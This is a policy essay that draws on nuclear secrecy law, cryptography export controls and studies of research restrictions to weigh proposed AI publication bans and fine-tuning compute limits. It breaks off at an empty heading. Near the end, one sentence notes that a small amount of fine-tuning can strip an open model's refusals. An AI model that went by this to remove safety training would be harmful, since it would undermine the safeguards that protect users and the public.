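The first draft of the law, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Congress found that line too hard to draw and controlled both. While a committee was working on the law, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (2021) suggests that the restricted data category might not exist without this leak.

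The Act controlled materials as well as ideas, but its controls on materials restricted researchers less. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the factories that made it, but universities and companies could own research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also had to distribute material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a weapon, and nobody needed a licence for unimportant quantities of uranium.

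These exemptions resemble the thresholds in the MIRI draft, which also leave small users alone. They have aged better than a limit on AI chips probably would, because the computing needed for a given AI capability falls threefold every year and the plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

Congress loosened the law in 1954, mainly because American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. The definition of restricted data hardly changed, but the Commission could now release data if there was no "undue risk". Previously, it could do so only if publication would not adversely affect security. From 1955, companies could apply for permits to see secret data useful for civilian power.

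The born-secret doctrine survived this reform, and restricted data is still a category in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. In June 2001 the Energy Secretary classified privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers as restricted data.

### What the secrecy stopped

Nuclear physics as a whole did well under the Act, which directed the Commission to fund research and supply radioactive materials for medicine. Secrecy did the most harm in areas close to weapons research, including public debate about weapons.

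In 1950, the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The same year, officials ordered everyone in the American nuclear establishment not to discuss technical information about the bomb. Wellerstein explains in *From classified to commonplace* that people found it hard to tell technical from non-technical information. As a result, the public never heard the serious objection that making hydrogen bombs would slow the production of atomic bombs.

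Nuclear secrecy also made people reluctant to discuss information that was already public. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that even scholars avoid some nuclear topics because they assume the important facts are secret. An AI publication ban could similarly discourage debate about whether the ban was working.

The controls also stopped commercial research. In the 1960s, four companies abandoned private work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at the Commission's request. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany went on to develop centrifuges together. American secrecy rules limited the British too, because they had used American data. In 1968 the British minister Tony Benn complained that his country was "absolutely tied hand and foot" to the Americans (quoted in Shapin 2021, *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*).

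Fears about centrifuges were justified. The machines are relatively cheap and easy to hide, and in the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for bombs. Stopping four American companies did nothing to prevent that. Even secrecy in every country might not have prevented it, because the Dutch designs were already secret.

Laser fusion shows how secrecy can favour insiders. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner and the businessman Keeve Siegel believed they could generate electricity by firing lasers at tiny pellets of fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-23* (1969) had recently put classified information on lasers in the restricted category if it revealed a use in atomic weapons. When Brueckner told officials about his results that October, they ordered him and Siegel to stop at once because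 the idea was too close to the hydrogen bomb.

A government laboratory at Livermore, California, had been working on laser fusion in secret since 1960. In 1972, after Siegel complained to the press, officials let Livermore's John Nuckolls describe the idea publicly. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015) calls this a huge blow to the two men, who lost most of their commercial advantage. The government decided when its private competitors could work and when its own scientists could publish.

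It is unclear how much time the two men lost. Scienceline reports that officials threatened Brueckner with jail. But in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner said that the Commission had been fair and had delayed the work by only a few months. Wellerstein adds that the letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

Secrecy wasn't the main reason the project failed. Brueckner's team thought that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite the fuel, and later admitted that this was about a thousand times too low. Livermore didn't get more energy out of a pellet than its lasers put in until December 2022, when it used about two megajoules. Its lasers heated a small cavity around the pellet, a method that Nuckolls had studied in secret and Brueckner's team never considered. More openness might therefore have saved the company some effort, but it would not have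 produced a power station in the 1970s.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, laser-fusion researchers were still asking for secret technology in the 1990s, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary declassified many files.

### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with little scientific training who had spent two years reading public sources and talking to scientists. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons. The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department asked them to remove the technical parts.

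American courts almost never allow a prior restraint, which is a government order that stops speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority said the government would need to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

The district judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that the government had met this test. His preliminary injunction of 26 March barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts until a full trial. He held that:

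- The article contained important ideas that were not available to the public.
- Publishing them would probably violate the Atomic Energy Act, which was clear enough to apply to a magazine.
- An injunction would be justified even without the Act.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though the country would still need large industries and many skilled people. He did not think it would let someone build a bomb in a basement. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation.

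Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to argue for low limits on chips. Warren never estimated how likely the article was to cause a nuclear war, and their argument has the same weakness.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction after its lawyers found that officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos for several years. Warren refused, ruling that an accidental release does not put a secret into the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. If courts applied the same rule to AI, a researcher could break the law by repeating something that anyone had been able to read.

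The government dropped its lawsuit after a newspaper printed a different account of the same secret in September, and Morland's article appeared in November. Wellerstein thinks officials backed down because they feared losing. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Warren's decision was a preliminary ruling by a single district judge, so it binds no other court, but no court has rejected it.

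No country that lacked hydrogen bombs when the article appeared built one during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. This suggests that publication did little harm. Wellerstein concludes that the real obstacles were materials, experience and a large nuclear industry. But the information might still have saved some time for a country that overcame those obstacles.

A court would probably find it harder to stop an ordinary AI paper. A method that makes training 10% cheaper is several steps away from a catastrophe, so the harm is neither direct nor immediate. Congress could instead pass a law that punishes researchers after they publish. That would not be a prior restraint, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override the Constitution.

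### Secrecy orders and voluntary review in cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later, three researchers at MIT described RSA, a practical system based on a similar idea.

In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineering society that discussing cryptography research at conferences might break the arms-export laws. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, went ahead with a talk that October. On the advice of the university's lawyers, he presented two papers in place of his students, who would have been more vulnerable to prosecution.

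The government then used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows officials to order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention, on penalty of up to two years in prison. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. So did Carl Nicolai and his three partners, private inventors in Seattle, for a voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in about two months and Nicolai's in about six.

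The direct harm was therefore small, though other inventors had reason to worry. Two cases are too few to show the usual effect of secrecy orders. To estimate it, economists have studied the thousands issued during the Second World War.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal power to review papers but settled for a voluntary system. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. One member of the group, Davida, dissented, arguing that restraints would damage the field. Many researchers took part, and open cryptography continued to grow.

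Voluntary review works only if everyone with a copy of the paper cooperates. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper in which one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, described an encryption method. Xerox agreed, but someone who had received the paper for review gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Secrecy worked better inside organisations. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought of public-key cryptography in 1970 and had worked out versions of the main methods by 1974. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but outsiders had the basic idea by 1976. In 1974, IBM discovered what is now called differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for attacking codes, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990.

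Outsiders needed about six years in one case and 16 in the other, much longer than the four months DeepSeek took to publish a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model. But cryptography had few outside researchers in the 1970s, and unlike DeepSeek, they didn't know anyone had already succeeded.

### Encryption as a weapon

Export controls did more damage than secrecy orders. Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition. A company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and posting it online could count as an export because foreigners could download it.

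From 1992, companies could easily export some software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same machines about 1,400 years.

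Foreign customers with no links to spies or terrorists therefore got poor protection. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015 security researchers discovered two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and websites into using weak export-grade encryption that programmers had never removed. A compulsory limit built into AI chips could also become a security problem long after a ban ended.

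The export controls didn't keep strong encryption from foreigners. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charges. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but not of a disk with the same code, although anyone abroad could type the code in from the book.

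In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export list, which still required licences. The government then gradually raised the permitted key length and in January 2000 removed most of the remaining restrictions. This is evidence against the prediction that technical limits always tighten. Online shops and software companies needed strong encryption, and their lobbying helped to loosen the limits. The Atomic Energy Act also became looser once industry wanted access.

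### The Bernstein and Junger rulings

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and in 1995 he sued. District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. She later found the State Department's licensing system unconstitutional, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules.

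In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed 2–1. It found that the rules were a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and courts could not review a refusal. The decision covered only source code that scientists use to express ideas. The judges did not decide whether compiled programs, which only machines can easily read, were also speech.

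That decision is no longer law. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a district judge dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003. Other judges may still find Patel's rulings persuasive but don't have to follow them.

Peter Junger's case left a stronger precedent. Junger, who taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code, but not the electronic version. A district judge sided with the government, reasoning that software mainly performs functions rather than expressing ideas.

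In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts should consider what the code can do, and that national security might justify some regulation. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, which had changed since the lawsuit began. The ruling still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

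Neither case gives AI researchers an absolute right to publish code. Together they suggest that review before publication would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had narrow criteria, short deadlines and quick appeals to a judge. The cases also show how hard it is to regulate code while leaving written descriptions free. AI can now turn a clear description of an algorithm into a working program, so regulating only the code would achieve even less than it did for cryptography.

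### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Cryptography was part of a wider argument in the early 1980s about whether American universities were helping the Soviet military. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

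The Corson report recommended no restrictions on most university research. It allowed limited controls on a few unclassified topics that met four conditions, which are a useful test for AI:

| Condition | Does frontier AI research meet it? |
|---|---|
| The field moves fast, and results soon lead to applications | Yes |
| The work has direct military uses or serves both civilian and military purposes | Often |
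| Sharing it would soon give the rival a significant military benefit | For some methods |
| The United States is the only source, or other sources control it equally well | No, because Chinese companies publish too |

A purely American ban on AI publications would not meet the last condition, though a treaty that also bound China might. But the remedies Corson's panel had in mind were mild. For example, researchers might have to send a paper to the agency that funded it when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes.

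President Reagan adopted an even simpler rule in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work, and agencies should consider this before they award a grant so that scientists know the rules before they start.

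Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that it contained a loophole. One gap is the directive's exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves Congress free to pass new ones.

Officials did not always follow the directive, and they added more restrictions on unclassified research after the September 2001 attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reported that the Defense Department told its agencies in 2008 to stop adding them. The department issued almost the same instruction two years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010). The repetition suggests that some officials still preferred informal controls.

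The directive would only partly protect AI researchers. It doesn't cover research that companies pay for themselves, which includes most work on frontier models. The government also can't use ordinary classification to keep a company's own ideas secret, because it applies only to information the government owns or controls. To ban publication, Congress would need to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which would override the directive for universities too.

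### How well the comparison fits AI

AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways and cryptography in others:

| | Nuclear weapons in 1946 | Cryptography in the late 1970s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the important knowledge | A small part of one secret project | Perhaps a few hundred outside government | Thousands or tens of thousands |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None, since ordinary computers were enough | Advanced chips |
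| Commercial use | Almost none | Limited, mainly in banking | Very widespread |
| Knowledge already public | Basic physics and an official outline of the bomb project | The most important new ideas | Most basic methods, but not companies' latest ones |

The number of AI researchers would make their methods hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. Ten people would have about a 90% chance of keeping it for a year, but 300 people would have only about a 5% chance. The wartime bomb project employed far more than 300 people. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of them knew they were building an atomic weapon, yet Soviet spies still infiltrated the project.

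AI's need for specialised chips makes it more like nuclear technology, and Scher and colleagues rely on this for verification. But it also determines how much secrecy can achieve. Suppose a group needs K years to learn how to build something and M years to get the materials, and does both at once. If secrecy adds s years to the learning, the project takes

max(K + s, M) years

If a country needs two years to design a bomb and eight years to make the plutonium, and does both at the same time, secrecy that adds three years to the design work does not delay the bomb. A group that already has everything except the method would lose the full three years.

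Wellerstein's low opinion of nuclear secrecy doesn't fully apply to AI. He told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough to build a complex technology, but gave a computer virus as an exception, because the code is the finished product. An AI algorithm falls in between, because it is useless without chips, but a group with a hidden cluster could use it immediately.

A better algorithm also reduces the number of chips a developer needs, which makes it more like a centrifuge than a bomb design. Centrifuges made enriched uranium easier to produce and enrichment plants easier to hide. Supporters of a research ban therefore have a stronger argument than the *Progressive* case suggests. However, the history of the centrifuge shows that restricting research in one country may only move it elsewhere.

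Commercial use would put pressure on controls on AI from the start. Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act for industry after eight years, and strong limits on encryption exports lasted only a few years after online shopping began. AI companies and their customers are a much larger interest group than either industry was then. Their influence could protect ordinary users from excessive restrictions, but it could also weaken a necessary ban. Companies might support a ban on publication, since it would keep competitors from learning their methods, while opposing limits on their own use of those methods.

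A ban could not make today's public AI methods secret again. Diffie and Hellman's idea had already spread by the time the NSA began to worry about it, and later controls mainly affected how companies could sell products that used it. An AI ban would have more to protect than those controls did, because AI companies have unpublished methods. Keeping those methods secret would be closer to the nuclear case, and it could begin with the companies' own security rules. Universities would be harder to include because they have no similar store of secrets and their researchers build on published work.

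## Studies that measured what research restrictions cost

Measuring how much research a restriction prevents requires estimating what scientists would have done without it. Studies usually compare changes in the restricted field with changes in a similar, unrestricted field. If the number of papers fell by 10% in the restricted field and grew by 20% in the other, the estimated loss is 1 − 0.9/1.2, or 25%.

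Researchers have applied versions of this method to three American policies. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied secrecy orders from the Second World War. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied security rules for dangerous pathogens, and Morse (2015) reports their results in a review, *Pathogen Security*. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, studied President George W. Bush's limits on federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) studied the same limits in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* and reached different conclusions.

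| Study | Restriction | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Secrecy orders on over 11,000 patent applications, 1940–1945 | Firms with fewer secret applications, and patents with shorter secrecy | Later patents and citations |
| Dias and colleagues | Registration, background checks and security rules for work on anthrax, Ebola and other agents | *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules | Papers per $1 million of funding |
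| Furman and colleagues | Federal money only for stem-cell lines that existed in August 2001 | Other countries, and research on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes | Papers citing the field's founding articles |
| Vakili and colleagues | The same policy, and stricter limits in ten other countries | RNAi and other stem-cell research | Share of the world's papers |

### Less work on the restricted topic

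Bush's policy was much milder than a ban. States, companies and donors could still pay for any embryonic stem-cell research, and scientists could get federal grants to work on the older cell lines. Even so, Furman and colleagues found that American follow-on research was 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–2003 and 29% lower in 2004–2007, relative to other countries and to the trend in RNA interference research.

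Part of the early drop probably had another cause. Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the policy can't explain most of the papers missing in 2001. Scientists may have held back after the 2000 election because they feared a stricter policy. The estimate also relies on citations to only 16 founding articles, so it misses any research that built on other work.

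Vakili and colleagues counted papers across the whole field and found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of embryonic stem-cell papers from 1999 to 2010, the same as their share of RNAi papers and more than their 29% share of other stem-cell papers. This finding is compatible with an early slump, which would barely affect the total because, by this count, scientists published only 42 of the 1,847 embryonic stem-cell papers through 2010 in the field's first five years.

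Legal limits had a clearer effect. The ten countries with constrained policies, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, typically made embryonic stem-cell research illegal but allowed other stem-cell work. They produced 11% of the embryonic stem-cell papers, roughly 60% less than their share of RNAi papers (25%) or other stem-cell papers (28%). The law may not explain the whole shortfall, because public disapproval could have put scientists off anyway. Classifying the countries also required judgement, since Germany, for example, allowed research on existing cell lines.

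The pathogen rules show that a restriction can make research much more expensive without reducing the number of papers. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules but the government also spent far more on the field, and the number of papers rose. What fell was the number of papers per dollar:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
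|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

Dias and colleagues estimated that costs rose twofold to fivefold, but research on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became more expensive. Adjusting for that, the increase was about 1.5-fold for Ebola and 3.7-fold for anthrax. Morse, who helped design the original rules at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, adds that these estimates don't account for the type of research funded. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost more than work on bacteria in a dish, regardless of the rules. The rules probably explain some of the increase, since about 40% of affected researchers in a separate survey said they had used research money for security upgrades. In another survey, 93% of respondents agreed that the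 government should regulate these agents.

### Less work near it

Secrecy orders also affected inventors who had never received one, because they could not read the secret patents and build on them. Gross compared secret patents from 1940, which typically stayed secret for years, with those from 1945, which typically stayed secret for months. After adjusting for trends in ordinary patents, the 1945 group received roughly 1.65 times as many later citations, which means long secrecy reduced follow-on work by about 39%. The study's main weakness is that the citation record begins in 1947, so it misses some early follow-on inventions.

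For firms with government research contracts, long secrecy did not measurably reduce the chance of a later citation, possibly because these firms could ask permission to share secret inventions. If that is the reason, the AI research that the MIRI draft would allow under supervision might be harmed much less than the research it would ban, provided supervised scientists could talk to one another.

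American researchers could switch from embryonic stem cells to adult or animal ones. If many had, American embryonic research should have declined more relative to other stem-cell research than relative to RNAi. But Furman and colleagues found a clear decline relative to other stem-cell research only in 2002 and 2003. This suggests that other American stem-cell research lost ground too, although other countries may have been expanding all their stem-cell research.

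The pathogen rules may also have discouraged work they did not cover. Dias and colleagues found that American scientists wrote fewer papers with foreign co-authors on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, but international collaboration on Ebola grew.

A pause in virus research is the most direct example of a restriction harming related work, but nobody seems to have measured how much harm it did. In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing funds for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or help them spread through the air between mammals, according to HHS's *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research*. KCUR (2014) reported that the pause also affected efforts to develop a small laboratory animal that could catch MERS, which scientists needed to study the disease. The director of the National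 Institutes of Health (NIH) later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them before the pause ended in 2017.

Dangerous virus experiments are hard to separate from useful ones because both use the same techniques. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues identified about 7,000 papers in which scientists had altered a pathogen's abilities (*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, 2023). They estimate that 29% of the papers describe both strengthening and weakening a pathogen, and that 24% relate to vaccines. Scientists often can't predict whether an experiment will strengthen or weaken a pathogen. These figures show how much work a broad rule could affect, but they don't compare research before and after the pause.

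### Movement abroad

American stem-cell scientists got around the funding limits partly by working with foreign scientists. Furman and colleagues found that papers by mixed American and foreign teams fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by purely American teams fell further. According to Vakili and colleagues, nearly 30% of American embryonic stem-cell papers had a foreign co-author. Americans chose partners from countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as partners from constrained ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5.

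Work also moved between U.S. states. California and a few other states began funding the research in 2005 and 2006, and from about 2007 their output rose while output in states without such funding fell.

Movement abroad makes the measured loss hard to interpret. Comparing embryonic stem cells with RNAi removes the general growth of foreign science, but not any growth that the American policy itself caused. Suppose the United States and the rest of the world each produced 100 papers a year beforehand. Both rows of this table would then appear as a 59% American decline:

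| Growth abroad caused by the policy | American papers | Papers elsewhere | World total (200 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 100 | 141 |
| 50% | 62 | 150 | 212 |

The world lost almost 30% of the research if nothing changed abroad, but gained 6% if research abroad grew by half. Some such growth is likely, since scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

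Research-security measures can harm collaboration even if they forbid no topic. From 2018 the NIH investigated American scientists over undisclosed foreign ties, mainly with China. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared scientists who had Chinese co-authors with scientists who had co-authors from other countries. After the investigations began, those with Chinese co-authors became less productive relative to the others, especially when the comparison accounted for their papers' influence. The data end in 2021, so the pandemic may explain part of the difference. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies is too recent for a similar study.

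### Recovery

American stem-cell research recovered before President Obama lifted the funding limits in 2009. Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a gap with other countries by 2007. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other institutions did not fully catch up during the study period. Rich universities could replace federal money with donations. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and Harvard scientists set up separate laboratories to keep the donor-funded work apart from federally funded research.

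The government cancelled nearly all its wartime secrecy orders in November 1945, but they affected some companies for much longer. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime patent applications in a field were all secret was 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to file any patent in that field than a firm with almost no secret applications. The gap lasted until at least 1960. It was 40 to 67 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, while large firms and government contractors showed no clear effect.

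Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because a firm can keep inventing and rely on trade secrets instead. Gross doubts that this explains the result, since large firms would be more likely than small ones to make that switch. More likely, small firms had moved into other work or stopped doing research, and found it too expensive to go back.

The inventions themselves recovered faster than the firms. Terms from secret chemical patents were almost absent from the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents. Most of the loss of follow-on inventions also came in the first few years. Gross found no sign that whole lines of research had permanently disappeared, or that the technology classes with the most secrecy orders grew unusually slowly after the war. However, those classes had already been growing quickly, and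 without a clean comparison group nobody can tell how much faster they might have grown without the orders.

### From these results to an AI ban

None of these policies was a worldwide ban, so they can only suggest a rough range for AI. Let s be the share of AI papers on restricted topics and n the share on closely related ones. If a ban prevents a fraction d of the restricted papers and e of the related ones, the total loss is

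s × d + n × e

For restricted work, d might range from 60%, about the shortfall in countries with strict stem-cell policies, to 100% if enforcement were perfect. For related work, e might range from zero to 40%, which is close to Gross's estimate for long secrecy. The table applies these ranges to the 12,000 or so papers that the five leading AI conferences publish each year. The shares in the table are only illustrative.

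| Scope of the ban | Restricted share (s) | Related share (n) | Papers lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of methods | 2% | 20% | 144 to 1,200 (1–10%) |
| Most work on efficiency and capability | 20% | 30% | 1,440 to 3,840 (12–32%) |

If the list were short, up to four-fifths of the loss would be in work that nobody meant to restrict. Clear definitions would therefore matter more to most scientists than the length of the list. The net loss to science would be smaller than the figure in the table, because many of the researchers would write papers on other topics.

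The stem-cell figures are a poor guide to a criminal ban because scientists could replace federal money with private donations. Under a ban, donations wouldn't help because the research itself would be illegal. The threat of prison would also deter people who were unsure whether the law covered them. If a treaty bound every country with a strong AI industry, researchers would have few places to move to. A criminal ban could therefore do much more damage than the funding limits did. A limit on public AI grants alone would mainly affect universities.

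AI research is easier to hide than stem-cell research. Studying embryos requires a laboratory and a supply of cells, but a scientist can test some algorithms on an ordinary computer. A ban on AI research could therefore stop less of the work it restricts than national bans on stem-cell research did.

Furman and colleagues and Vakili and colleagues treat the American rebound as evidence that science is resilient, but the drafters of an AI treaty would see a similar rebound as evidence that the treaty had failed. If the ban worked, restricted research would not recover until governments lifted it, and Gross's results suggest that many small companies might not return even then.

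## Open-source software and released model weights

Many people use AI research without reading papers, through free software or models they can download. A ban could affect three kinds of shared work. General software, such as the PyTorch library, lets people build and train neural networks of every kind. Training code and recipes are the programs, settings and data choices used to produce a particular model, and released weights are the finished model.

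| Shared work | MIRI draft | Plan A | Sanders and Casar outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software | No limit on existing versions, possible limits on new features | Possible bans on particular methods | No mention |
| Training code and recipes | Restrictions on improvements | Compulsory publication by frontier developers | No mention |
| Released weights | Continued use of old models, with a limit on further training | Continued use of old models, but no new ones after 2030 | No mention |

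### PyTorch and training recipes

The MIRI draft could affect new versions of PyTorch, though it would not affect the copies people already have. The draft's list of frontier methods includes optimisers and ways to split training across many chips, and PyTorch provides both. In 2025 PyTorch added Muon, the optimiser that roughly halved the computing Moonshot needed for training. A similar addition might be illegal under the draft, even though radiologists and astronomers use the same library.

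A major PyTorch release can contain about 3,000 changes. If 2% of them raised this kind of question, the maintainers would need 60 answers from officials before each release. They might leave out the doubtful features instead.

Plan A would make frontier developers publish their training code, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce a model exactly. One of the plan's authors explains in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that most of the training data would go into a closed database, which only AI systems could audit fully.

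Sanders and Casar don't mention open-source software or model weights in their outline, but they would ban any system that people can "easily" modify into a superintelligence. This wording most threatens developers who release weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model. Sanders and Casar also want a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which the agency could not do if thousands of people had copies.

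### Why nobody can recall a released model

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is 1.1 terabytes, so it fits on a consumer hard drive and takes about two and a half hours to copy over a gigabit connection. The copy works without any contact with Amazon. Amazon could delete the original and fix the next version, but it cannot change or switch off the copies.

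Closed models are different because people use them through the developer's computers. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If Anthropic had released the weights, the ban would have done little to stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

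Governments would have more control over where people run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, so it needs 1.5 terabytes of memory even if each weight is compressed to four bits. The largest cluster of H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored has 16 chips, with 1.28 terabytes between them. The model would fit on 16 newer chips with more memory, or run slowly from a computer's ordinary memory. Ergo would fit on eight H100s. Anyone without such hardware could still rent chips in a monitored data centre.

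### How much fine-tuning the MIRI draft allows

Scher and colleagues would let people train an existing open model further with up to 10^22 FLOP, or with up to 10^23 if inspectors approve. At six operations per weight for each word fragment, the amount of text a developer can use is

D = L / (6 × N)

where L is the limit in FLOP and N is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment. Like many large models, Ergo uses only some of its weights at a time, about 55 billion.

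| Model | Word fragments without permission | Word fragments at the legal maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 70 billion weights, all in use | 24 billion | 238 billion |
| Ergo, 55 billion weights in use | 30 billion | 303 billion |

The legal maximum for Ergo is equivalent to about 2.5 million books. A hospital adapting the model to its own records might use 100 million fragments of text. This would take 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP, one three-hundredth of the computation that requires permission. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore remain legal and unsupervised.

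Reinforcement learning uses up the allowance faster because the model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts adds about two operations per weight for each fragment. If an attempt at a programming task took 50,000 fragments, Ergo could make about 4.5 million attempts before reaching 10^23 FLOP, enough for 71,000 tasks at 64 attempts each. A company could probably make a good specialist tool within that limit, but it is harder to say whether it could make a much stronger general model.

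Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the drafters worry about post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out only in July, with particularly large gains in repeated coding and debugging. The MIRI limit would have allowed the update if Moonshot used less than 10^23 FLOP and inspectors approved the methods.

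The limit applies to each training run, and the draft doesn't specify whether successive runs count together. Twenty groups could each add 9 × 10^21 FLOP to the same open model, pass on the result, and reach a total of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP without reporting anything. The drafters could apply the limit to all the training a model has received since the treaty began, but inspectors would then have to trace the history of files that anyone can copy and rename.

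The 10^23 limit also would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards. Teaching a model to answer requests it used to refuse takes very little training, far less than the amount that requires permission. The limit is useful only against attempts to make a model more capable.

### How far open models are behind

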